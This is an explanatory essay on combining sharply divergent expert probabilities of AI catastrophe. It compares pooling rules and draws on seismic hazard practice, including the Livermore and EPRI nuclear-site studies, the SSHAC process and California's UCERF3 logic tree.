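# Combining sharply divergent expert models of AI catastrophe into usable probabilities: what seismic hazard practice offers

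## The problem: estimates that differ by factors of hundreds, and the simple ways to combine them

An estimate of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is usually the probability that AI will cause harm above some threshold, such as human extinction, within some period, such as the years to 2100. Here, *AI catastrophe* means any such harm. The threshold varies from study to study, so a probability means little unless its threshold is stated. Experts' estimates differ by factors of hundreds, and people who need a single number mostly take an average or a median. Earthquake hazard analysts working on nuclear power plants had much the same problem in the 1980s. They eventually adopted a more laborious practice, in which a named team evaluates the competing models, gives each a weight, records its reasons, and answers to a panel of reviewers.

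In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked a group of sceptics and a group of concerned experts how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' initial median was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

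To use either figure, a regulator would need to know exactly which event it refers to and by what date, and the definition here supplies both. The regulator would also need to know the spread of opinion, because a 5% on which everyone agrees should be handled differently from a 5% that averages 0.1% and 10%. The reasons also have to be traceable, so that someone who doubts one step can change it and see how much the answer changes. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard and judged the methods on similar grounds, including whether a method lets analysts state their uncertainty.

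### Randomness, ignorance, and the model behind a number

Risk analysts divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatory variability* is randomness in the process itself, which remains even for someone who has the right model. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA)* (Baker, 2008) uses recordings from the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan to show how widely shaking scatters around a prediction. Instruments between 1 and 3 km from the rupture recorded shaking from 0.15g to more than 1g (g is the acceleration of gravity). *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing which model or parameter value is right. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides it further into uncertainty about parameters, about models, and about completeness, meaning whatever the analysis left out.

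For a one-off event, a single probability mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* that an analyst could separate them by asking how often the event would occur across many similar situations, but that one-off events often have no sensible set of such situations. AI catastrophe seems to be such an event. Two experts may both answer 10% for different reasons. The first may think the outcome is a matter of chance, with a one-in-ten probability. The second may give a 10% chance to a model in which catastrophe is nearly certain and a 90% chance to one in which it is nearly impossible. Evidence about which model is right would move the second expert's estimate close to 0% or 100%, but might barely change the first's.

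Their numbers match even though their models, meaning the steps and inputs that lead to the number, are different. Estimates from the same model can also differ widely. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that experiments on more dangerous strains of influenza would start a pandemic. Both came from the same toy model, which combines the probability of a laboratory infection with that of a biosecurity failure, but they differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. Their average is about half the larger estimate and does not show which input caused the difference. Anyone with both calculations can find that input and study it.

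### Three pooling rules

Suppose that $n$ experts give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, with weights $w_i$ that sum to one. The simple rules for combining them are these:

- The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic mean, $p = \sum_i w_i p_i$.
- The *median* is the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values when $n$ is even.
- The *geometric mean of odds* averages the logarithms of the odds and converts back to a probability:

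$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This last rule is also called the logarithmic pool. Log-odds measure the strength of evidence, so *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets the result as the belief of a hypothetical expert whose evidence has the average strength of the experts' evidence.

Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.1%, another gives 25%, and the two are weighted equally. The linear pool is 12.6%. To find the geometric mean of odds, we convert 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999 and 25% to odds of 1 to 3. Their product is 1 to 2,997, and the square root of that is about 1 to 54.7, which is a probability of 1.8%. The table adds some variations.

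| Experts' probabilities | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 25% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.1%, 50% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.01%, 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| 0.001%, 0.1%, 25% | 8.4% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 0.1%, 25%, 75% | 33.4% | 25% | 9.1% |

The linear pool is sensitive to high outliers. Doubling the higher estimate roughly doubles the pool, while cutting the lower one tenfold barely changes it. An equal-weight mean of $n$ experts is always at least the largest estimate divided by $n$, so a single 25% in a panel of three guarantees at least 8.3%, whatever the other two believe. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to low outliers. Each time one of three experts lowers their estimate by a factor of ten, the pooled odds fall by a factor of about 2.2, with no lower limit above zero. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow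 Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) notes that an expert who answers exactly zero forces the pool to zero. The rule is symmetric, so an estimate of 99.999% would raise the pool as strongly as one of 0.001% would lower it. For catastrophes, though, most of the room for extreme answers is near zero.

The median resists outliers at both ends, but it is unstable when a panel splits into two camps with nobody in between, because it falls in whichever camp is larger. Adding the expert who estimated 0.001% moved the median from 12.6% to 0.1%, and adding one who estimated 75% instead would have moved it to 25%.

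How much the choice between these rules matters depends on the decision. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that for two reports, the equal-weight mean and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%, so someone who only wants to know whether catastrophe is more likely than not can use either. But a regulator who has promised to act at 5% would act on the equal-weight mean of 12.6% and not on the geometric mean of 1.8%.

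### Which rule fits which disagreement

Tammet and colleagues also work out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is right when the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. Their example is a claim about "Cambridge", which may mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, its probability is 55%. Rival models of AI risk fit this description if exactly one is right and each is weighted by its probability of being right. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean from a similar case, in which one expert gives 1%, another gives 10%, and the listener has no idea which to trust.

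The geometric mean is exact under other conditions, for instance when both reports are based on the same evidence. If the experts hold separate pieces of evidence about the same case, both rules understate what the evidence jointly supports. Two experts who start from 50% and each reach 80% on independent evidence together justify 94%, but either kind of averaging gives 80%. AI experts share most of the public evidence, hold a little of their own, and also disagree about which model applies, so these considerations alone don't determine which rule to use.

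The usual theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is *external Bayesianity*, which means that pooling the experts and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating each expert and then pooling. Suppose the experts at 0.1% and 25% both learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Their probabilities rise to 1.0% and 76.9%. The geometric mean of odds gives 15.4% in either order, but the linear pool gives 59% if the analyst pools first and 39% if the analyst updates first. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) sets out the general result that, among rules that use only the experts' probabilities for the outcome in question, logarithmic pools whose weights sum to one are the only ones with this property.

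This objection to averaging is weaker than it looks, because it depends on holding the weights fixed. If the weights express how likely each expert's model is to be right, evidence pointing towards catastrophe should also shift weight towards the model that gave catastrophe the higher probability. Bayes' rule moves the weights here from 50/50 to 24/76, and the result is then 59% whether averaging comes before or after updating.

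The linear pool has its own useful property, marginalization, which means that merging outcomes before or after pooling gives the same result. Suppose one expert gives 1% to catastrophe through misuse and 1% to catastrophe through loss of control, and another gives 1% and 20%. Averaging the probabilities for each route and then adding them gives 11.5%, and so does averaging the experts' totals of 2% and 21%. With the logarithmic pool, pooling before adding gives 5.9%, while adding before pooling gives 6.9%.

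### The record on ordinary questions

Once questions resolve, researchers can score the rules for combining forecasts, usually with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Simple rules tend to score similarly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, gives 0.1140 for the mean of ten forecasts, 0.1142 for the mean without the highest and lowest, and 0.1138 for the median. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean in forecasting-tournament data, which is consistent with the median's resistance to outliers.

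In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions. They formed 1,121 pairs from 70 language-model forecasters and checked how often a pair's combined forecast matched the strongest forecaster in its comparison group, which was never one of the pair. The plain mean matched it for 6.2% of pairs and the equal-weight mean of log-odds for 4.6%. On the looser test of coming within 5% of the strongest forecaster's score, the plain mean succeeded for 30.8% of pairs and the log-odds mean for 33.5%. A linear pool with weights learned from half of the data matched the strongest forecaster for 28.1% of pairs, so learning the weights made far more difference than the choice between the two means.

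Forecasters also use a correction called *extremizing*, which multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor above one and so pushes the result away from 50%. As Peng and colleagues summarize the rationale, averaging compresses probabilities towards the middle, and forecasters hold partly independent information that together warrants more confidence than any of them has alone. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

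There are three reasons to doubt that this record carries over to AI catastrophe. First, ordinary questions mostly test the rules in cases where they give similar answers. For experts at 30% and 50%, the mean is 40.0% and the geometric mean of odds is 39.6%. Second, the Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If no catastrophe occurs, forecasts of 1.8% and 0.15% differ by about 0.0003 in score, although one is twelve times the other. Third, learning weights requires many resolved questions of the same kind, and nobody has these for events that would leave nobody to keep the record.

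Extremizing is the riskiest method to carry over to this problem. With a factor of two, it turns 0.1% and 25% into 0.03%, lower than either expert's estimate. That would be correct if both experts had started from 50% and updated on independent evidence. If they had started from 1%, one expert's evidence lowered the probability and the other's raised it, and the formula that Tammet and colleagues give for this case returns 3.2%, above the unextremized 1.8%. For rare events, even the direction of the correction depends on the starting probability, which the experts may not share.

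### Experts who think alike

All the simple rules count ten experts as ten separate opinions unless somebody changes the weights. Wilson and colleagues show what can go wrong, using the example of whether a pump in a water pumping station will fail in a flash flood. The probabilities are synthetic but follow a real elicitation. Eight experts gave probabilities between 0.33 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.41, and two gave 0.09 and 0.11, with a mean of 0.10. The experts' written rationales fall into the same two groups.

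Weighting the experts equally gives 0.35. But eight people who reason the same way from the same evidence provide much less information than eight independent experts would. Wilson and colleagues built a two-level model in which each expert's probability varies around a group value, and each group value varies around an overall value. The model shifts weight from the larger group to the smaller, giving a combined probability of 0.30. Weighting the two groups equally would give about 0.26.

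The adjustment requires two judgements. Someone has to decide which experts to group together, and the person combining the estimates needs a prior belief, which can dominate the answer when the model's settings give the experts little weight. Wilson and colleagues tested a related model for continuous quantities on 45 past studies, where it clearly beat equal weights. However, they did not group the experts in that test, so it provides little evidence about the grouping step.

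Panel composition matters more with AI because the camps are so much further apart. If eight experts say 25% and two say 0.1%, the mean is 20%, the median 25% and the geometric mean of odds 9.4%. If two say 25% and eight say 0.1%, the same rules give 5.1%, 0.1% and 0.32%. The results differ only because the organizers invited a different mix of experts.

### How seismologists state a hazard

Earthquake analysts draw a *hazard curve* rather than give a single probability of "a disastrous earthquake". For each level of shaking, the curve gives the yearly frequency with which shaking at a site exceeds that level. For example, shaking might exceed 0.3g with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year. The reciprocal of that frequency, 1,000 years, is the return period. Bradley traces the method to Cornell and Esteva.

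Baker explains that analysts calculate the curve in five steps, because nobody has the thousands of years of recordings at the site that would give it directly. They identify the sources of earthquakes, estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each magnitude, work out the distances to the site, predict the shaking for each combination, and add up the results, weighted by probability. To estimate how often each magnitude occurs, they can use the Gutenberg-Richter law, $\log_{10}\lambda_m = a - bm$, where $\lambda_m$ is the rate of earthquakes above magnitude $m$. Since $b is typically close to 1$, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so records of frequent small earthquakes can help analysts estimate the rate of rare large ones.

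Each curve includes aleatory variability, while epistemic uncertainty produces many curves, one for each combination of models and parameter values. Analysts weight these curves using a branching diagram called a logic tree. At any level of shaking, they can then report the mean of the curves, the median, or another *fractile*, the value below which a stated share of the weight lies. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues, in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*, use the spread among these published curves to measure how much uncertainty a study has captured.

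The mean hazard is a linear pool, so high outliers drive it. If a model with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year gets 90% of the weight and a model with 1 in 100 gets 10%, the median is 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 900. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which display results from the 2023 US hazard model, carry a warning that where outliers dominate, a branch close to the mean may lie far from the 50th percentile. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* nonetheless argues that when a decision requires one number, the mean is always preferable to a fractile, because it fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents of safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Under that policy, a few extreme expert judgements can determine the hazard estimate for a nuclear plant.

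## The Livermore and EPRI studies of the 1980s: how one expert in five moved the average

In 1982 the U.S. Geological Survey suggested that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. Such earthquakes are rare there and the historical record covers at most about 350 years, so any estimate would depend heavily on expert judgement. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at all 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains, and recommended that the nuclear industry do its own study for comparison. A consortium of utilities funded that second study at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), and it covered 56 of the sites.

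Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) explain in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the two studies' mean hazard curves differed significantly for most sites, but their medians were much closer. Anyone who needed a mean therefore got a very different answer from each study, and at the time nobody fully understood why.

### How each study used its experts

Livermore used 11 experts on seismicity and five on ground motion. The seismicity experts divided the eastern United States into source zones and described how often earthquakes of each magnitude occur in each zone. The ground-motion experts anonymously chose models of *attenuation*, the weakening of shaking with distance from the earthquake. Both groups worked mainly through questionnaires, though the seismicity experts also had a feedback meeting.

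Livermore then paired every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert and drew 50 random sets of inputs from the ranges that each pair had given. Krinitzsky's *Earthquake Probability in Engineering*, a lecture that attacks the whole exercise, says this made 11 × 5 × 50 = 2,750 hazard curves for a typical site. One of Livermore's stated aims was to preserve the experts' diversity of opinion in the final result. The weights came from the experts' ratings of their own expertise, so they were not strictly equal, but nobody reduced an expert's weight because his model looked wrong. NRC's *Summary of Results and Conclusion*, which covers an earlier trial of the method at ten sites, lists one seismicity expert's self-ratings for four regions as 7, 9, 9 and 10.

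EPRI divided 50 experts into six teams, each meant to combine geologists, seismologists and geophysicists. The teams shared a database and attended workshops, so a member with an unusual view of the seismicity had to persuade colleagues from other disciplines before that view entered the calculation. The two studies also differed on technical points, such as soil conditions at each site, which Livermore allowed for and EPRI did not. But some experts took part in both studies, and the inputs they supplied were broadly similar.

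### The fifth expert

The US Department of Energy (DOE) needed hazard estimates for its own nuclear facilities, and tried to reconcile the two studies in DOE's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves at Department of Energy* (1992). Its working group suspected the fifth of Livermore's ground-motion experts, whose attenuation model produced much higher hazard than the others. For each nuclear site, the group took the yearly frequency of shaking above 0.20g on Livermore's median curve and divided it by the frequency on EPRI's median curve. A ratio of 2 means that Livermore's median frequency was twice EPRI's. DOE's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992) gives the median, mean and standard deviation of these ratios across sites:

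| Sites | Fifth expert | Median of the ratios | Mean of the ratios | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | Included | 1.67 | 2.78 | 2.76 |
| | Excluded | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.71 |
| Soil sites | Included | 1.68 | 3.59 | 3.77 |
| | Excluded | 1.24 | 2.30 | 2.39 |
| Rock sites | Included | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.60 |
| | Excluded | 1.02 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| All except Gulf Coast | Included | 1.62 | 1.99 | 1.09 |
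| | Excluded | 1.01 | 1.22 | 0.68 |

The "mean of the ratios" column gives the ratio between the two studies' median hazard curves, averaged over many sites. The table does not compare the studies' mean hazards. For a typical site, Livermore's median was about two-thirds higher than EPRI's when the fifth expert was included, and almost identical to it when he was left out.

He did move the median, by a factor of about 1.6, but there is a limit to how far one expert in five can move it. Suppose the five have equal weight and every curve based on his model lies above every curve based on the other four. Half of the total weight must lie below the overall median, and all of it comes from the other four experts, who hold 80% of the weight. The overall median is then the 62.5th percentile of their curves (0.5 ÷ 0.8) instead of the 50th. It stays there whether his estimates are ten or a thousand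 times theirs.

The mean has no such limit. If his frequency is 20 times that of each of the other four, he supplies five-sixths of it.

The fifth expert explains only part of the gap. DOE also compared the spread of each study's curves. At 0.20g, EPRI's 85th percentile was typically about 3.5 times its median. Livermore's was about 11.2 times its median with the fifth expert and still 7.2 times without him.

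We can roughly estimate the effect on the mean by assuming that each study's curves follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. EPRI's mean is then about twice its median, while Livermore's is about 15 times its median with the fifth expert and about six times without him. When the difference in medians is included, Livermore's mean is about 12 times EPRI's with him and about three times without him. The real curves were not exactly lognormal, but the calculation puts Livermore's mean at about the 88th percentile of its own curves, which is consistent with DOE's finding that it generally lay above the 85th.

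Much of the remaining spread came from each expert's reported uncertainty about his own inputs. In an example from the ten-site trial, differences between the experts' best estimates accounted for only about half of the range between the 15th and 85th percentiles. The way Livermore had asked about uncertainty was therefore an obvious thing to examine.

### Asking for a line or for two points

Livermore had asked its seismicity experts to describe each source zone with a Gutenberg-Richter line, giving a best estimate and a range for its intercept $a$ and for its slope $b$.

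The trouble is that the two errors are linked. Records of small earthquakes hold the line in place at low magnitudes, so an expert who thinks that the line may be steeper must also think that its intercept may be higher. Separate ranges lose most of that connection. The ten-site trial contains a good example, in which one expert put the rate of earthquakes above magnitude 3.5 in a certain zone at 0.10 per year, with a narrow range of 0.087 to 0.102. His ranges for $a$ and $b$ were much wider, and the rates they imply depend on how the two are paired:

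| Values taken from the expert's ranges | $a$ | $b$ | Yearly rate above magnitude 3.5 | Yearly rate above magnitude 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 4.18 | 1.48 | 0.10 | 0.00015 |
| Low intercept, shallow slope | 3.41 | 1.27 | 0.09 | 0.00036 |
| High intercept, steep slope | 4.52 | 1.57 | 0.11 | 0.00011 |
| High intercept, shallow slope | 4.52 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 0.0046 |

The first three rows roughly agree with what he believed about small earthquakes. The last row gives nearly 12 times as many small earthquakes as his upper limit, and 30 times as many earthquakes above magnitude 5.4 as his best estimate. Livermore assumed only a partial correlation between his two values, so its random draws could still pair a high intercept with a shallow slope. Such draws can raise a mean a great deal, though they have little effect on a median.

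In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again, using interviews instead of questionnaires. Sobel describes the procedure in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for 69 Nuclear Power Plant Sites*. The interviewers began by explaining what had been wrong with the earlier questions. Each seismicity expert received graphs comparing the observed earthquake rates with the rates that his earlier answers implied. He then estimated the rate, with its uncertainty, at magnitude 3.75 and at a second magnitude three-quarters of the way from there to the largest he thought the zone could produce. If that largest magnitude was 7.75, the second was 6.75. Livermore could still calculate the slope of the line through the two points, but the experts were now judging quantities they could compare with a catalogue of earthquakes.

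Livermore made a similar change for the ground-motion experts. After a workshop on recent research, they estimated the shaking itself for particular cases, such as a magnitude 5 earthquake 10 km away, and gave their uncertainty. Livermore combined their answers into a composite model. Sensitivity tests gave the same hazard with the composite as with the experts' individual models, so the averaging did not cause the change in the results.

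Mean hazard at 0.2g fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. The new seismicity inputs alone reduced it by a factor of about 5, and the new ground-motion inputs alone by a factor of 1 to 10. Livermore did not revisit where the source zones lay. The seismicity experts' preferred rates barely moved, but every expert's uncertainty shrank at all magnitudes. The main change was that the experts stopped unintentionally endorsing very high rates of large earthquakes.

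This is good evidence that the wording of the questions caused much of the original disagreement, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. The experts also saw new data, talked to an interviewer, and knew that their earlier ranges had caused trouble, any of which might have led them to narrow their ranges. On the ground-motion side, the fifth expert had also changed his attenuation model, so the factor of 1 to 10 reflects both that change and the new questions.

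Draft results for the Savannah River Site, a DOE nuclear complex in South Carolina, help to separate the two. The mean there fell by a factor of about eight at 0.20g. DOE judged that the fifth expert's new model had a relatively minor effect at that site, because the site is on deep soil and his original model had mattered most on rock. Most of the fall must therefore have had other causes. The gap between the two studies narrowed after the revision but did not close, and it remained widest at soil sites and in areas with few earthquakes.

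### Whether to drop him

DOE could not wait for the revision. Its working group concluded in *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992) that neither study's mean should serve as the single hazard curve for a facility. An analysis of Savannah River had found that Livermore's mean depended on the curves above about the 90th percentile, and the group doubted that curves so high were realistic, though it admitted this was controversial. It decided to use the two studies' medians, leaving the fifth expert out of Livermore's, and to apply a correction factor of 1.65 or 1.80 as a substitute for the mean.

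In DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), the group defended excluding him on the grounds that the draft results for Savannah River fitted the correction better without him than with him. He had also changed the model in question, so the group was not discarding a view he still held in full.

The comparison with Savannah River is weaker than it looks. The draft mean was lower largely because the other experts had narrowed their ranges, so it would have favoured any correction that lowered the hazard, whether or not his original model was wrong. The group also knew before it decided how removing him would change the result. It kept all six EPRI teams, although one analyst had compared some of their inputs with the historical record and suggested that they underestimated how often earthquakes occur. Removing only the high outlier brings two studies' results closer together, but both may then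 be too low.

Keeping the fifth expert at full weight is also hard to defend. The mean is the right summary if the weights express how likely each model is to be correct, but nobody at Livermore had judged that his model had a one-in-five chance. His weight was roughly one-fifth because the panel had five members. Someone needed to examine his model and decide how much weight it deserved, but neither Livermore's procedure nor DOE's exclusion of him involved that step.

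### Krinitzsky's case against pooling

Krinitzsky, an engineering geologist, thinks the fault lay in pooling expert opinion at all. He accepts that averages do well on simple judgements: when he asked 23 colleagues to draw a two-inch line, the average was only 7% off. But he sees no reason for errors to cancel when some of the experts are using the wrong model. In a 1975 exercise, seven engineers with extensive test data predicted how far a clay layer beneath an embankment would settle. Two were almost exactly right, but the average prediction was 2.75 inches and the actual settlement was 0.66. The engineers also predicted how much higher the embankment could go before it failed, and there the average of 15.8 feet was closer to the true figure of 18.7 than any individual answer.

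He also doubts that everyone on such panels is competent. In his own survey, three respondents predicted shaking of 0.03g to 0.05g for a site in Mississippi where the earthquakes of 1811 and 1812 had been strong enough to cause damage. They had used attenuation curves from the western United States, where shaking dies away much faster. Livermore asked its experts how certain they were of their source zones and redrew the maps accordingly, which made the maps less alike. One expert's map, which Livermore kept in the calculation, ended up with a single zone covering the whole eastern United States, implying that the largest earthquakes are as likely in Louisiana's coastal marshes as at New Madrid, Missouri.

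He proposes instead that one investigator gather the evidence, reach a conclusion, submit it to expert reviewers, and decide which of their advice to accept. He thinks a technician using source zones he had helped draw could read off reasonable design values for the 69 plants in half a day, for about $100, compared with the $1.2 million that Livermore's study had cost.

His examples show that averaging cannot replace checking. But his method gives a design earthquake without estimating how often stronger shaking should occur, so it cannot answer the NRC's question. It also makes the result depend on one set of zones, when the experts had a real disagreement about where to draw them, even if some of their maps were poor.

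### What the committee of 1997 concluded

The NRC, DOE and EPRI sponsored the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, to work out how such studies should use experts. The committee concluded that differences between hazard studies came more from procedure than from earth science. It based this judgement on many hazard studies and did not search the Livermore and EPRI studies in detail for errors, but the re-elicitation supports the same conclusion.

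The committee identified confusion about the experts' role as one procedural fault. An expert may argue for a favourite model or evaluate every model that the profession takes seriously, and an analyst who mistakes the first kind of answer for the second will misjudge the uncertainty. The committee built what became the SSHAC process to represent the range of interpretations that informed specialists could defend, along with the credibility of each. It did not expect experts to reach consensus. Instead, a person or team called the *technical integrator* evaluates the proposed models, weights them on a logic tree and takes responsibility for the result.

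The committee still accepted equal weights if the experts had first questioned one another and each had tried to describe the views of the whole profession. If equal weights would still misrepresent those views, the person leading the study could set unequal weights or use judgement instead of fixed weights. The sponsors warned that rigid equal weighting could let a single outlier dominate the final hazard estimate. Under the committee's procedure, the fifth expert would have had to defend his attenuation model to the other four before anyone calculated a mean.

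## California's earthquake forecast: how a logic tree is built and what its weights mean

Nobody at Livermore had judged how much weight the fifth expert's model deserved. With a logic tree, analysts must decide how much weight each alternative deserves in every part of a hazard calculation. Kulkarni and colleagues proposed logic trees for seismic hazard in 1984, according to *logic trees*, a page in the OpenQuake software manual, which now describes them as essential.

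*Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, Version 3 (UCERF3)* (Field, Biasi and colleagues, 2013) uses a large logic tree to estimate the long-run rate of earthquakes of each magnitude across California. This version of the forecast is time-independent, so it ignores how long ago each fault last ruptured. The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) used it for California in its 2014 national hazard model. The California Earthquake Authority, a home insurer that must by law base its rates on the best available science, supported the work.

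### Seven choices and 1,440 paths

The tree has seven branching points where more than one alternative carries weight:

| Question | Alternatives, with weights |
|---|---|
| Where are the large known faults? | Fault Model 3.1 (0.5), Fault Model 3.2 (0.5) |
| How fast does each fault slip? | Geologic (0.3), Zeng (0.3), NeoKinema (0.3), Average Block Model (0.1) |
| What magnitude and slip does a rupture of a given size have? | Five scaling relationships (0.2 each) |
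| How does slip vary along a rupture? | Tapers towards the ends (0.5), uniform (0.5) |
| How many earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more occur in the region each year? | 6.5 (0.1), 7.9 (0.6), 9.6 (0.3) |
| How large can earthquakes away from the known faults be? | Magnitude 7.3 (0.1), 7.6 (0.8), 7.9 (0.1) |
| Where do earthquakes away from the known faults occur? | Map from the previous forecast, UCERF2 (0.5), new map (0.5) |

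Multiplying the numbers of alternatives gives 2 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 paths, each a complete model of California's earthquakes. Two other branching points add no paths because only one alternative at each has any weight.

A path's weight is the product of the weights of its branches. The path that takes Fault Model 3.1, the Zeng slip rates, any one scaling relationship, tapered slip, 7.9 earthquakes a year, a maximum magnitude of 7.6 and the new map has a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0036, or 0.36%. The 120 paths that share this weight, the highest of any, account for 43% of the total, while the lowest-weighted paths have 0.0025% each.

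For each path, a computer searched for a set of rates, one for each of more than 250,000 possible ruptures, that fit the path's slip rates, the dates of prehistoric earthquakes found in trenches, and the region's overall mix of magnitudes. Many different sets fit about equally well, so the team ran the search ten times per path and averaged the results.

If path $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives the result $h_i$, the mean result of the tree is

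$$\bar{h} = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

The yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more is an easy case because it depends on only one branching point. Its weighted mean is 0.1 × 6.5 + 0.6 × 7.9 + 0.3 × 9.6 = 8.3. This is a linear pool, like the average of a panel of experts but taken over models, and it is just as sensitive to high outliers.

### Who chose the weights, and why

A five-member executive committee made the final decisions after public workshops and with advice from a review panel that followed the whole project. For nuclear sites, the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* gives similar jobs to a technical integration team and a participatory peer review panel.

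The committee felt that weighting the slip-rate models needed special expertise, so it consulted nine specialists, whose suggested weights varied widely. The geologic model matches the measured offsets of faults exactly, but about 30% of California's faults have very weak geologic data or none. NeoKinema fits satellite measurements of ground movement best, with average misfits a third as large as those of the Zeng and block models. The Zeng model fits the satellite data while changing the geologic rates as little as possible. The Average Block Model divides the crust into blocks and gave some suspiciously high slip rates at their edges, which may be an artefact of the method.

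Powers, Shome and Petersen (2017) explain in *Deaggregation of Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard* how the final weights were set. NeoKinema and the block model each began with a weight of 0.2. The team cut the block model to 0.1 because of its high slip rates and gave the other 0.1 to NeoKinema. This kept the total weight at 0.6 for models that lean on geology and 0.4 for those that lean on satellite data. NeoKinema's weight rose by half, to 0.3, without any new evidence in its favour. Someone who saw only the final weights would probably think the 0.3 reflected the team's assessment of NeoKinema alone.

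Like the Department of Energy with its fifth expert, the team cut the block model's weight after seeing how the model affected the hazard maps. But the team had a physical reason to distrust the high values, and it kept the model in the tree.

Two of the nine specialists, Timothy Dawson and Ray Weldon, had built the geologic model, and both also sat on the executive committee. *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)* (Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini, 2023) describes a SSHAC process in which a scientist may first argue for a model and later evaluate other people's models. Dawson and Weldon were evaluating a set that included their own. This doesn't show that the weights are wrong, but a reviewer would want to know it and can learn it from the report, which lists the members of every committee.

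The other weights have a mixture of grounds:

- The two fault maps got equal weight because specialists broadly agreed about which faults were ambiguous and had no reason to prefer either map. The scaling relationships did too, because the data favoured none of them.
- Observations favour tapered slip, but in this model it produces too many small earthquakes at the ends of faults, so uniform slip got the same weight.
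- The weights on the yearly number of earthquakes lean upwards because the period since 1850, which had no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more, was probably quieter than the long-run average.
- A maximum magnitude of 7.3 away from known faults would mean that a great deal of movement there happens without earthquakes, and there is little evidence for earthquakes as large as 7.9. The middle value therefore got most of the weight.

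The equal weights on the two maps of off-fault earthquakes are harder to justify. The new map uses a smoothing method that had done better in formal forecasting tests, and some of the team preferred it. The team had good reason to be cautious, because those tests mostly concerned earthquakes of about magnitude 4 to 5, and it wasn't sure the method would work as well for the larger earthquakes that cause most damage. But the team also hesitated to favor the new map because preliminary calculations showed that it would change the hazard significantly, which is a reason to check the map carefully but not evidence that the old one is right.

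### What the tree adds to an average

When the team lost confidence in the block model, it could shift some of that model's weight to another slip-rate model and leave every other branching point unchanged. If it had instead averaged 20 seismologists' overall estimates of the hazard in Los Angeles, it would have had to ask each of them how much they had relied on the block model to make the same adjustment.

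The tree also gives a full distribution of results, which can be far more informative than the mean. At Redding, in northern California, the distribution has two peaks because the city is close to a cluster of small earthquakes that the new map keeps tightly concentrated and the old map spreads over a wide area. The mean falls between the peaks, where few of the tree's paths lie. A panel of experts also produces a distribution, but it wouldn't reveal that the two peaks come from different ways of smoothing the map.

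To find out which choices cause the spread, Field and colleagues calculated a hazard map for each of the 1,440 paths. They averaged the maps that shared one alternative, such as the 360 that use NeoKinema, and divided the result by the average of all 1,440. If the ratio is close to one everywhere, the choice hardly matters. The slip-rate models mattered most, followed by the maps of off-fault earthquakes and the scaling relationships. The fault maps and the total number of earthquakes mattered in some places. The maximum magnitude off the faults and the variation of slip along a rupture had very little effect anywhere, so further argument about them would be of little use.

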